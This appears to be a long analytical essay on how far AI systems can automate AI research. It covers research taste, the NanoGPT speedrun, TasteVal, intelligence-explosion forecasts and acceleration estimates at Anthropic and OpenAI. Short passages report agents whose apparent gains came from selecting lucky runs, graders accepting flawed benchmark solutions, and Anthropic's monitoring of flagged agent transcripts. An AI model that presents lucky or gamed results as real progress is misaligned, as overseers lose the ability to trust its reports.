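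The 2026 system replaces expert opinion with automatic experiments. One model proposes ideas in ordinary language, a coding model implements each idea in an existing program, and a GPU cluster runs the program and returns a score. Si and colleagues tested the system on two problems. One came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The other was improving GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, for teaching mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

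Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each searched for ten rounds, proposing 80 ideas per round for the speedrun and 50 for the mathematics problem. After the first round, half of the new ideas combined earlier ones that had beaten the starting program, and the other half had to differ from earlier ideas. The share of combinations grew in later rounds.

| Problem | Starting program | Best search result | Best human result |
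| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speedrun, training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

In mathematics, Sonnet 4.5 narrowly beat the best human result, which came from students on a Stanford course who had the same assignment and training time. It did so by removing two standard parts of GRPO and carefully tuning the settings. On the speedrun, the search nearly halved the training time, which on a logarithmic scale is about a fifth of the way from the starting program to the human record of 2.1 minutes. That record took many people about a year and a half, so it is a harsh comparison for ten rounds of search. Still, only Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the rounds went on, while the other two models tended to stall early.

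An idea's score also depends on which model writes the code. When Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the mathematics problem, 84% ran successfully, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, so some of the ideas that failed may have been good.

### When volume can replace selection

Most of the ideas were poor. GPT-5's algorithmic ideas for the speedrun (those that needed new code) averaged a loss of 3.89, far worse than the starting program's 3.255. Its ideas for changing settings averaged 3.254. But its best algorithmic idea reached 3.170, better than the 3.195 from its best change of settings. A laboratory that can test every idea needs only the best result to be good, so it can use a model that proposes many bad ideas.

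*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a similar case. An agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days, testing each with about five minutes of training on one chip. About 20 changes helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. The 97% failure rate mattered little because each test was so short.

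Choosing ideas well becomes more valuable as experiments get more expensive. Suppose one idea in 40 works and each test takes 3 GPU hours, so a laboratory uses 120 GPU hours on average to find a useful idea. A researcher who picks ideas that work twice as often saves 60 of those hours, worth $150 at $2.50 an hour. If each test took 30,000 GPU hours, the same skill would save $1.5 million per useful idea.

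Even small tests can take a lot of compute in total. If every speedrun test ran for its full 25 minutes on eight GPUs, one ten-round search took about 2,700 GPU hours, 67 times the budget of a TasteVal run. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas help larger models. Proposing more ideas doesn't help if small tests screen out the ones that work only at larger scale.

Generating many ideas is also of little use if they are all alike. Si and colleagues used the experiment scores to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. For the mathematics problem, the average score of its ideas rose from 25% to 34%, counting failed runs as zero, but the best score in each round, which usually matters more to a research group, showed no clear improvement. For the speedrun, 51 of 128 ideas in the first round were one of two simple changes, and by the end 119 were. The training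 rewarded each idea for its own score, so the model learned to propose safe, simple ideas rather than complicated ones that often failed to run.

### How new the ideas are

TasteVal provides some evidence about originality. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. A *tuned* submission follows an existing recipe or an obvious standard approach. A *composed* submission combines published components in a new way but leaves each one essentially unchanged. A *modified* submission changes the structure of at least one component, and an *invented* one includes a component not found in the literature.

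None of the 540 submissions was an invention. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 individual experiments from the most efficient tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones, and found no inventions. Most submissions were classed as tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5, and as composed in runs above 0.5. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for each earlier model.

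The human experts' submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. With 24 experts, 8% is only about two submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn don't explain why the experts changed so little, but they probably had little reason to do more. Each task was new, so nobody had tried the known methods on it, and a good combination of them could improve the score a lot. Redesigning a component might take several failed attempts, each using part of the 40 GPU hours, and the score depended on results rather than originality.

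The experts also invented nothing under the same conditions, so the models' lack of inventions is weak evidence that they can't invent. Claude Fable 5.0 assigned the labels after searching the web. This took some judgement, because most new components in machine learning resemble older ones and the line between "modified" and "invented" is blurry.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a better place to look for invention, because competitors have already used many of the known methods. Competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, according to Cunningham and Shetty. One human contribution was Muon, a new optimiser (the rule for updating a model's parameters during training), which cut the time by 21%. Developers have since used Muon in much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, one by replacing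 slow loops with library calls and the other by merging two GPU operations.

But some of the largest gains came from existing techniques and tools. A bundle of known techniques gave a 32% speed-up, and importing FlexAttention, a tool for one of the main calculations in a Transformer, gave 30%. An AI system that only combines existing components could therefore still be very useful, as long as somebody keeps inventing new ones.

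### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. Low apples are shallow improvements, such as better settings, and high apples are deep ones, such as Muon. People can reach the entire tree. Agents pick more cheaply but can only reach the lower part. The share of apples left on the tree is:

apples left = s × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − s) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

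Here s is the share of apples that agents can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find unpicked apples. Suppose agents can reach half the apples (s = 0.5), and that r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.1 per $1,000 spent.

| Budget | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 32% | 10% |
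| $2,200 | 44% | 20% |
| $6,900 | 50% | 50% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 86% |

The agents find more apples than people would on the same budget, until that budget reaches about $6,900. Running a second agent at that point would achieve almost nothing, because it would search the same bare branches. The laboratory would save money by switching back to people much earlier, after spending about $2,200 on agents, because from then on a dollar spent on people yields at least as many apples. People alone would have needed about $5,900 to find what the agents find for $2,200, so the agents save about $3,700.

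After the switch, people pick the remaining apples at the same proportional rate as before, so the agents have moved the work forward without raising its later pace. Each new generation of AI models therefore produces a one-time jump, whereas in the usual growth models better AI keeps research going at a faster pace.

The jumps can still lead to self-sustaining progress if they help developers build a model with a longer reach. Suppose raising the agents' reach by one step exposes enough new apples to raise the next model's reach by 1.2 steps. Successive gains then keep growing, from 1 step to 1.2 to 1.44 and so on. If each step leads to only 0.8 of a step, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds five steps. The outcome depends on how many apples hang just above the agents' current reach, which nobody has measured. Cunningham and Shetty call this part of the model "just a proof of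 concept".

The fixed limit on reach is a simplification, because agents also help people work faster and a human discovery often gives agents something new to tune. Companies release models so often that a series of jumps may look like smooth progress. Cunningham and Shetty also draw on scattered examples to estimate loosely how much agents could add to well-optimised algorithms in March 2026, giving about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another.

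### How far an agent's budget goes

In the example, the agents' advantage ends at a budget of $6,900. METR (2026) calls this the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people and an agent make equal progress on the same problem. Above it, people are more cost-effective. The budget covers experiments as well as wages or the cost of running the agent.

To estimate horizons for the NanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. It then ran agents six times, starting from the competition's 78th record, a program that trains the model in about 86 seconds. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated horizons between zero and $3,000.

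GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1's apparent progress disappeared when METR retested their final programs, so they had only been selecting lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real but small improvements, since a horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a gain of about 1.2% at the human rate. METR thinks the competition's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

Two interviews are a weak basis for estimating the cost of human work, so the dollar figures could be far off. Comparisons between models should be more reliable because they all use the same estimate of human cost. The agents also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better setup to make the same improvements much cheaper, but not to increase the size of the largest improvement the agents can find. This fits the apple-picking model, in which picking faster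 doesn't help an agent reach higher apples.

Agents with a short horizon on such a heavily optimised program may still be strong elsewhere. On four TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the human experts at lower cost. People never became more cost-effective than the model within the observed budgets, so the horizon on these tasks is not well defined. The difference may come from the model, since Opus 5.5 is newer than any that METR tested, or from the TasteVal tasks, which were also new and probably had many easy improvements left. Testing Opus 5.5 on the speedrun would help separate these explanations, provided it had not already learned about later records.

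### Why choosing problems is hard to test

A speedrun has a fixed goal, and anyone can measure progress towards it with a clock. Peer review is one possible score for research without a fixed goal. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to test The AI Scientist, a system that proposes research directions, discards ideas too close to published work, runs experiments and writes papers. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop in 2025. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three papers scored above the average acceptance threshold, but the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

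People still chose the general direction. The workshop supplied the theme, and Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They say that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at greater total cost. This is another case where producing more output could replace selection, though someone would still have had to find the good papers afterwards. Yamada and colleagues also list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures.

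Peer review scores are also noisy. Yamada and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which human reviewers' decisions on the same papers matched with a balanced accuracy of 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Those reviewers could read finished papers, while someone choosing a problem has only a proposal and no results yet to show whether it is a good choice.

TASTE, the benchmark of safety research proposals by Baig and colleagues, tests judgement at this earlier stage. But as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, it scores answers against experts' preferences rather than the results of doing the research. A model with better judgement than the experts would therefore lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

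### Testing the next step

Anthropic has tested a smaller kind of choice, the next step in an investigation such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing. It selected 129 moments, from sessions between January and March 2026, when one of its researchers working with Claude took a detour that delayed the investigation. Claude models saw only the work before the detour and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

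The selection favours the models, because the researcher's choice had room for improvement in all 129 moments, so a sensible but ordinary suggestion might often have won. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison. It repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Neither figure is a win rate for typical decisions. Suppose Mythos Preview won 64% of the time when the researcher chose badly and 20% of the time when the researcher chose well. Researchers would have to choose badly in more than two thirds of decisions for the model to win half of them overall. I doubt that experienced researchers are wrong that often, although many real decisions probably fall between the two groups.

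Hindsight could also distort the judge's decisions, because the judge had access to the outcome of the researcher's choice, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. An untested alternative tends to look better next to a visible failure and worse next to a visible success, so the 64% may be too high and the 20% too low. A Claude judge may also be biased towards suggestions that resemble its own. The 20% result shows that it doesn't pick Claude's suggestion every time, but a smaller bias is still possible.

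The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments and judged the results the same way. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The test also measures experimental taste more than the ability to choose problems, since the researcher had already decided that the crash was worth investigating.

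### What happens when people supply the problem

Anthropic's agents have done much better on a complete project with a clear score. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% matches the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matches the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

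The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But they had much more working time than the two people, who would have worked 80 hours between them in an ordinary week. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and created the scoring rubric, so the project provides strong evidence that agents can search for solutions but little evidence about whether they can find problems worth solving.

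Anthropic argues that incremental research may be enough for rapid progress. New designs as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. This seems to describe accurately how researchers spend their time, but the rare ideas may still account for most of the gains. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that they did in the years up to 2023.

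Anthropic also suggests that research taste may improve like other abilities that AI systems once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny. The next-step results are consistent with this, but they cover only small decisions. Anthropic reports that working with highly capable models has given its employees far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Better idea generation will add more, and someone will still have to decide which projects get the compute.

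## Whether better research taste alone could sustain acceleration

The AI Futures Project expects that if AI systems start an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, better research taste will be the main cause. A laboratory that chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips. If it uses what it learns to build AI systems with better taste, progress might keep accelerating without more chips or coders.

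### Taste against rising difficulty

The project's model multiplies experiment throughput (X) by research taste (Q) to get research effort, which then drives algorithmic efficiency (A). Leaving out a constant, the growth equation is:

yearly improvement in A = A^(1−β) × Q × X

Suppose AI systems do all the research, X stays fixed, and taste rises with efficiency as Q = A^m, where m is the number of times taste doubles each time A doubles. Yearly improvement is then proportional to A^(1−β+m). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(m−β). Growth therefore speeds up only if m is greater than β, so AI systems must get better at research faster than research gets harder.

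Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the last. If β is 1 and m is 0.8, that ratio is about 1.15, so a first doubling of 12 months is followed by doublings of 13.8 and 15.8 months. If m is 1.2, the ratio is about 0.87, and the next two doublings take 10.4 and 9.1 months. An endless series of these doublings would take about 93 months in total, so A would become infinite in less than eight years. Something would have to stop this growth before then, such as a limit on how good judgement can get.

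The project calls this kind of acceleration a *taste-only singularity*. Progress can be very fast without one, because companies also add chips and improve their coding systems. According to a reader's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the model's median simulation has no taste-only singularity but still gets from an automated coder to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) in five years.

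### Estimating m from human researchers

The modellers had no direct measurement of how taste improves with A, so they estimated m in two steps. They first considered how much human researchers differ, assuming that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. On a bell curve, the 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. If every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, that factor is about 1.5.

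The modellers then estimated how quickly AI systems' research taste moves up this scale, based on how fast AI had crossed the human range on various other measures.

Their central values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. This β isn't comparable with the 1.01 in the earlier calculation, because the model already applies diminishing returns to labour and compute when it calculates throughput. With these values, A must rise about 16-fold to double taste. Each doubling of A takes about 5% longer than the last, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer, so the central case falls slightly short of a taste-only singularity.

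A modest change to the human comparison would reverse that result. The table keeps β at 0.315 and assumes AI systems gain the same number of standard deviations each time A doubles.

| Top researcher compared with the median | m | Length of each doubling of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times as good | 0.13 | 14% longer than the last |
| 3.7 times (the model's value) | 0.25 | 5% longer |
| 5.3 times | 0.32 | about the same |
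| 10 times | 0.44 | 8% shorter |

It would be very hard to measure human researchers well enough to tell 3.7 from 5.3. One of the modellers cites a survey with 12 responses to support using a constant factor per standard deviation, but advises taking it "with a huge grain of salt".

Very high salaries are also compatible with every row of the table. Meta allegedly offered packages worth $100 million to recruit top researchers from OpenAI, but pay that high doesn't require an enormous gap in ability. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* explains how someone only twice as good as the median could earn far more. A small improvement in quality is worth a lot to a company with a billion users, and even more if the company thinks it is in a race for a very large prize.

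### How likely the modellers think it is

The December 2025 forecast used parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers. A taste-only singularity was possible in 38% of his simulations. In 17%, each doubling of research speed took less than 70% as long as the one before, which requires m to be more than about twice β. Roughly that pace was the median case in the group's earlier *AI 2027* forecast.

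Simulations in which AI mastered coding early were more likely to have strong feedback from taste. Among those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened faster than in the *AI 2027* median. This correlation partly reflects the modellers' assumption that AI systems which improve quickly at coding also tend to improve quickly at taste.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses, so the 38% mainly reflects the modellers' uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, trusts the model less on what happens after automation than on when automation arrives. He also wants to check whether its conditions for a software-only singularity leave something out. The value of β also affects the arrival date. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a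 higher β was one of the two changes that most delayed near-complete automation of AI research.

With the parameters Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, the probability of a taste-only singularity is 51%. The earlier figure of 38% used someone else's parameters, so the rise doesn't measure how much the group changed its mind. The 51% may also be out of date, since the AI Futures Project published another update in November 2026, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

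### Putting TasteVal's measurement into the forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the indirect estimate of how fast taste improves with a direct one by plotting each model's compute multiplier on TasteVal against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo's parameters imply a doubling about every 8 points.

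Replacing 8 with 4.6 raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% in 10,000 simulations. It also moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the probability of superintelligence before 2030 from 46% to 69%.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". They assume that the rate since GPT-5.2 continues, and that the multiplier grows as fast per ECI point in frontier research as in small projects on one chip. They also assume that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the parts it measures. Little evidence supports this last assumption. If the omitted parts improve more slowly, the 88% is an upper bound.

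The 95% interval around 4.6 runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points. This includes Kokotajlo's 8, so TasteVal alone doesn't rule out his original value. The result also depends heavily on the recent change in trend. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. On that estimate, m would be about 0.98 at the new rate, roughly three times Lifland's β, and about 0.29 at the old rate, slightly below his β. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models, but the large gap between the two values of m depends on the three or so doublings since December 2025. Diminishing returns to extra compute could account for part of that acceleration, as the earlier discussion of TasteVal explained.

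A doubled compute multiplier also may not mean doubled taste, because some of the gain may come from shorter experiments, which save compute but no coding. If all the gains on TasteVal came from shorter experiments, an m of 0.98 would fall to about 0.44, using the figures in the earlier throughput example. That is still above Lifland's β, but by much less.

Jaffe and Sherburn also added taste to the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself if each ECI point raises the natural log of research effort by more than about 0.154. In the original version, more capable AI helps only by getting more research work from each unit of compute that runs AI researchers. TasteVal adds a second effect, in which better taste gets more progress from each unit of experiment compute. A doubling every 4.6 points is a log increase of ln 2 / 4.6, or about 0.151, per point.

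In a fully automated laboratory, their figures imply this condition:

e × 0.151 + (1 − e) × γ > 0.154

In this condition, e is the share of research spending that goes to experiments, and γ (gamma) is the return to researcher quality, meaning the extra work from each unit of compute that runs AI researchers. Since 0.151 is slightly below 0.154, taste alone falls just short of sustaining acceleration even if nearly all the money goes to experiments. γ has to exceed about 0.157 if half the money goes to experiments and about 0.21 if 95% does, so a value above 0.21 is enough for almost any split. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, and most of that range is above 0.21.

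This requires that γ doesn't already include experimental taste, which is questionable because choosing good experiments is normally part of being a good researcher. The result is also sensitive to the measured rate. At 8.8 points per doubling, the slow end of TasteVal's interval, taste would contribute only 0.079 per point, about half of what is needed. Finally, the result requires that the laboratory spend nothing on human researchers. If a third of the budget still goes to people, only values in the upper half of the range for γ are high enough. Once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget, no value in the range is high enough.

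### How far taste could rise above human level

A taste-only singularity also requires that taste can keep improving. Kokotajlo argues in *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* that it has plenty of room to improve. He guesses that the very best researchers have perhaps ten times as much taste as those at the 90th percentile, despite having almost the same brains, genes and experience. If such small differences can have such large effects, human taste is probably far from any limit. He also sees no sign of researchers clustering at the top.

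Kokotajlo then imagines a human population trillions of times larger. He thinks it would include people with fairly ordinary brains who had at least ten times as much taste as today's best scientists. Evolution has explored only a tiny part of the range of possible minds, so AI systems a thousand times larger or more experienced than a person should be able to do much better. He suggests that a researcher with enough taste could work out the next design from experiments that others have already done.

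The gap he describes is larger than the one in the model. A factor of 3.7 between the median and the 99.9th percentile implies a factor of only about 2.2 between the 90th and the 99.9th. On the same figures, if a field of two million people grew a trillionfold, its best member would have about five times as much taste as the best person today. That is less than Kokotajlo suggests, but it still leaves a lot of room above human level.

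The figures for such extreme people are guesses. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* calculates that someone seven standard deviations above the median in a field of two million would be the best person from 400,000 Earths. Human variation probably ends between seven and nine standard deviations, so no possible person could be compared with an AI system above that level. A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* asked whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times better, as the formula implies. One of the modellers replied that the full model includes a limit on taste, and that the simple formula is a good approximation around the human range. The limit prevents absurd results, but it isn't evidence about how fast AI systems would improve after passing the best humans.

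Kokotajlo's argument also concerns how far taste could improve, whereas m depends on how quickly AI systems improve. Taste could improve a thousandfold even if each doubling took longer than the last. He leaves open whether doublings would get faster, and points out that better taste would add to gains from faster AI researchers, more copies of them and better coding. Together these might sustain acceleration even if taste alone could not.

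The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that developers could improve taste quickly by training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more practice than any human could get. Developers could then use the predictions to choose which experiments to run. Greenblatt guessed that, with gains in taste included, algorithms ten times better might be worth 20 times as much research labour instead of 10, but he had no strong view on the size of the effect. Jaffe and Sherburn note that AI companies may not yet be training for taste directly. If they start, taste could improve faster than it has so far.

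### Whether taste multiplies everything

In the project's equation, doubling taste doubles progress however good taste already is, whereas the gains from coding shrink as coding improves. This difference allows taste to drive the loop in the model, but the modellers assumed it when they chose to multiply Q by X.

Suppose a project takes ten rounds of experiments, one of which is a full-sized test that better judgement can't replace. Doubling taste halves the other nine, so the project takes 5.5 rounds. Doubling it again brings the total to 3.25. Because the full-sized test always remains, better taste can make the project at most ten times faster. With β at 1 and m at 1.2, that one round would end a taste-only singularity almost immediately, because progress would stop accelerating once taste was 1.8 times as good as at the start.

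Kokotajlo suggests that enough taste could replace experiments altogether, which would remove this limit. But this assumes that existing results contain the necessary information, which is doubtful for the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found give most of their benefit in large training runs.

A better defence is that taste can increase what each experiment achieves as well as reduce how many a laboratory needs. If a laboratory uses its one unavoidable test on an idea worth ten times as much, it makes ten times as much progress with the same compute. This gain has no obvious ceiling, but it depends on choosing problems and having original ideas, the parts of taste with the least evidence of progress.

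### Experience that goes out of date

In the model, an AI system's taste depends only on effective compute. But people also develop taste by running experiments and seeing the results. AI systems seem to benefit from similar experience, as Wang and colleagues found when they gave models records of earlier experiments.

If taste comes partly from experience, it loses value as the field changes. A researcher who had spent years learning which LSTMs train well would have found much of that knowledge useless after the switch to Transformers. Faster progress makes experience outdated sooner, but a laboratory with fixed experiment compute can't gather new experience much faster.

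Even a moderate loss could turn acceleration into slowdown. With m at 1.2, each doubling of A makes AI systems about 2.3 times better at choosing experiments. If the new methods also make existing judgement a fifth less useful, taste improves only 1.84-fold, equivalent to an m of 0.88. If β is 1, each doubling of A then takes longer than the last, whereas without the loss each would take less time.

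AI systems have an advantage over human researchers because every copy can learn from every experiment in the laboratory, while humans have to pass on their experience through papers and conversation. Some taste also remains useful on new problems. The system that Wen and colleagues trained on older research ideas also did well on newer ones, and the best models do well on TasteVal even though its tasks are new to them. But both tests mostly involve familiar kinds of research, and nobody has measured how much taste remains useful after a change as large as the move to Transformers. Researchers could get a first estimate by training a model only on experiments from before such a change and testing its predictions on later ones.

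### Narrow gains and broad ability

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI systems may automate AI research but doubts that broad superintelligence would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A laboratory could keep improving its models' test scores and believe it was approaching superintelligence, while the models gained little ability outside the laboratory.

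Reed's main premise is that AI systems get good at what they can practise. Code on the internet records programmers' actual work, but for most other jobs the internet mainly has descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Even in coding, scores can be misleading. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

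Reed responds to three proposals for getting around the shortage of practice. More efficient learning doesn't help if there is no relevant data to learn from. Simulations are no use if the laboratory can't check them against the real world, and some information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until people act. A system that keeps learning after release might manage without prepared data, but its developers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method works best.

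Reed calls part of the argument a guess, and concedes that skills from reinforcement learning may carry over to new tasks better than he thinks. His objection is also weaker against the loop itself than against what people expect it to produce. AI research has practice data that other fields lack, because a laboratory can run an experiment and see the result. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at AI research while remaining poor at running a company or negotiating a treaty. Results on TasteVal's secret tasks suggest that gains in experimental taste carry over to new research problems, at least small ones with clear scores.

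Goodhart's law could still weaken the loop. If a laboratory keeps whichever changes raise its benchmark scores, A may seem to double while the models' research ability improves by less than usual, which lowers m. Choosing problems is especially vulnerable because there is no agreed way to score it.

The modellers acknowledge some of these gaps. The AI Futures Project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. Its model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and Lifland expects that modelling data properly would lengthen the forecast a little. Kokotajlo suggests that AI systems could make up for learning inefficiently by pooling the experience of all deployed agents. Reed also thinks the missing practice has to come from deployment, but expects that to be slow and expensive. If Reed is right, how soon AI systems became good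 at other work would depend on how quickly businesses and governments let them practise on it, even if m were well above β.

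## How the parts combine when humans still do some of the work

AI can speed up a laboratory long before it can do all of the laboratory's research. While people still do part of the work, the gain from better AI depends on which component is holding up the others, and the bottleneck changes as AI takes over more components.

### Why the limit keeps moving

Suppose a project has five components that each take a fifth of the time, and extra work on one can't make up for a shortage of another. AI makes them ten times faster, one after another:

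| Components that AI has made ten times faster | Speed of the whole project |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 3.6 times |
| 5 | 10 times |

Speeding up the first component makes the project only 22% faster, while speeding up the fifth, after the other four, nearly triples its pace, even though each component originally took the same amount of time. If AI sped up coding first and choosing problems last, coding would seem to have contributed little and choosing problems would seem decisive, but the opposite order would make coding seem decisive. So which component matters most depends on which ones AI has already taken over.

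Code review became a limit of this kind at Anthropic once Claude wrote most of the code, and an automated reviewer then took over part of the reviewing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also says that computing power may matter more as other limits ease.

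How much the remaining human work limits progress depends on whether researchers can change the mix of work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined this using Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day as before. If research needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half of people's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, so an eightfold rise is hard to reconcile with fixed proportions. Kwa assumes that each line is as good as before and calculates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output, though others at METR disagree. The assumption is doubtful because the extra code is probably worth less.

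### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would also find the problem, decide what to do about it and deploy the solution.

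Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Somebody still has to write the high-level prompt, so Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research while people chose every problem.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the index measures shares of working time, and that people need a tenth of the time they needed without AI for tasks Claude leads, half for tasks at AL3, and all of it for the last 10%. Labour would then be about 2.2 times as productive as without AI. If the tasks Claude already leads needed no human time, productivity would rise only to 2.4 times the level without AI. If Claude instead came to lead all the AL3 work, it would rise to 5.3 times, and people would spend more than half of their remaining time on the 10% that AI barely helps with.

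Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Ratings that were consistently too high would inflate the 26%, but that alone would not explain such a steep rise in six months.

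Supervision could itself become a limit. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week. Having people spend five minutes on each would take more than 200 full-time employees. Anthropic has AI review them first and passes about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

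By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In May, their total working time had still been less than the staff's. But agents still needed a lot of steering. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

An intervention may take little of a researcher's time. If a researcher spends 15 minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task, the agent has still saved most of a working day. The figure is therefore compatible with a large speed-up, but someone had to notice that the agent was going wrong.

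OpenAI's records also suggest which components people have handed over. Agents used to write mainly research and infrastructure code. They still write that code, but now do much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with faulty experiments because so few came. High-level planning remains a minimal fraction of the text that agents produce. This is partly because plans are short, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, but it also fits OpenAI's statement that people still make these decisions.

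Each active experimenter at OpenAI now runs more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. This rise coincided with greater use of agents, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Whether the pace has doubled

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on the combined effect of these parts. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

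Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Eighty per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so on this estimate AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

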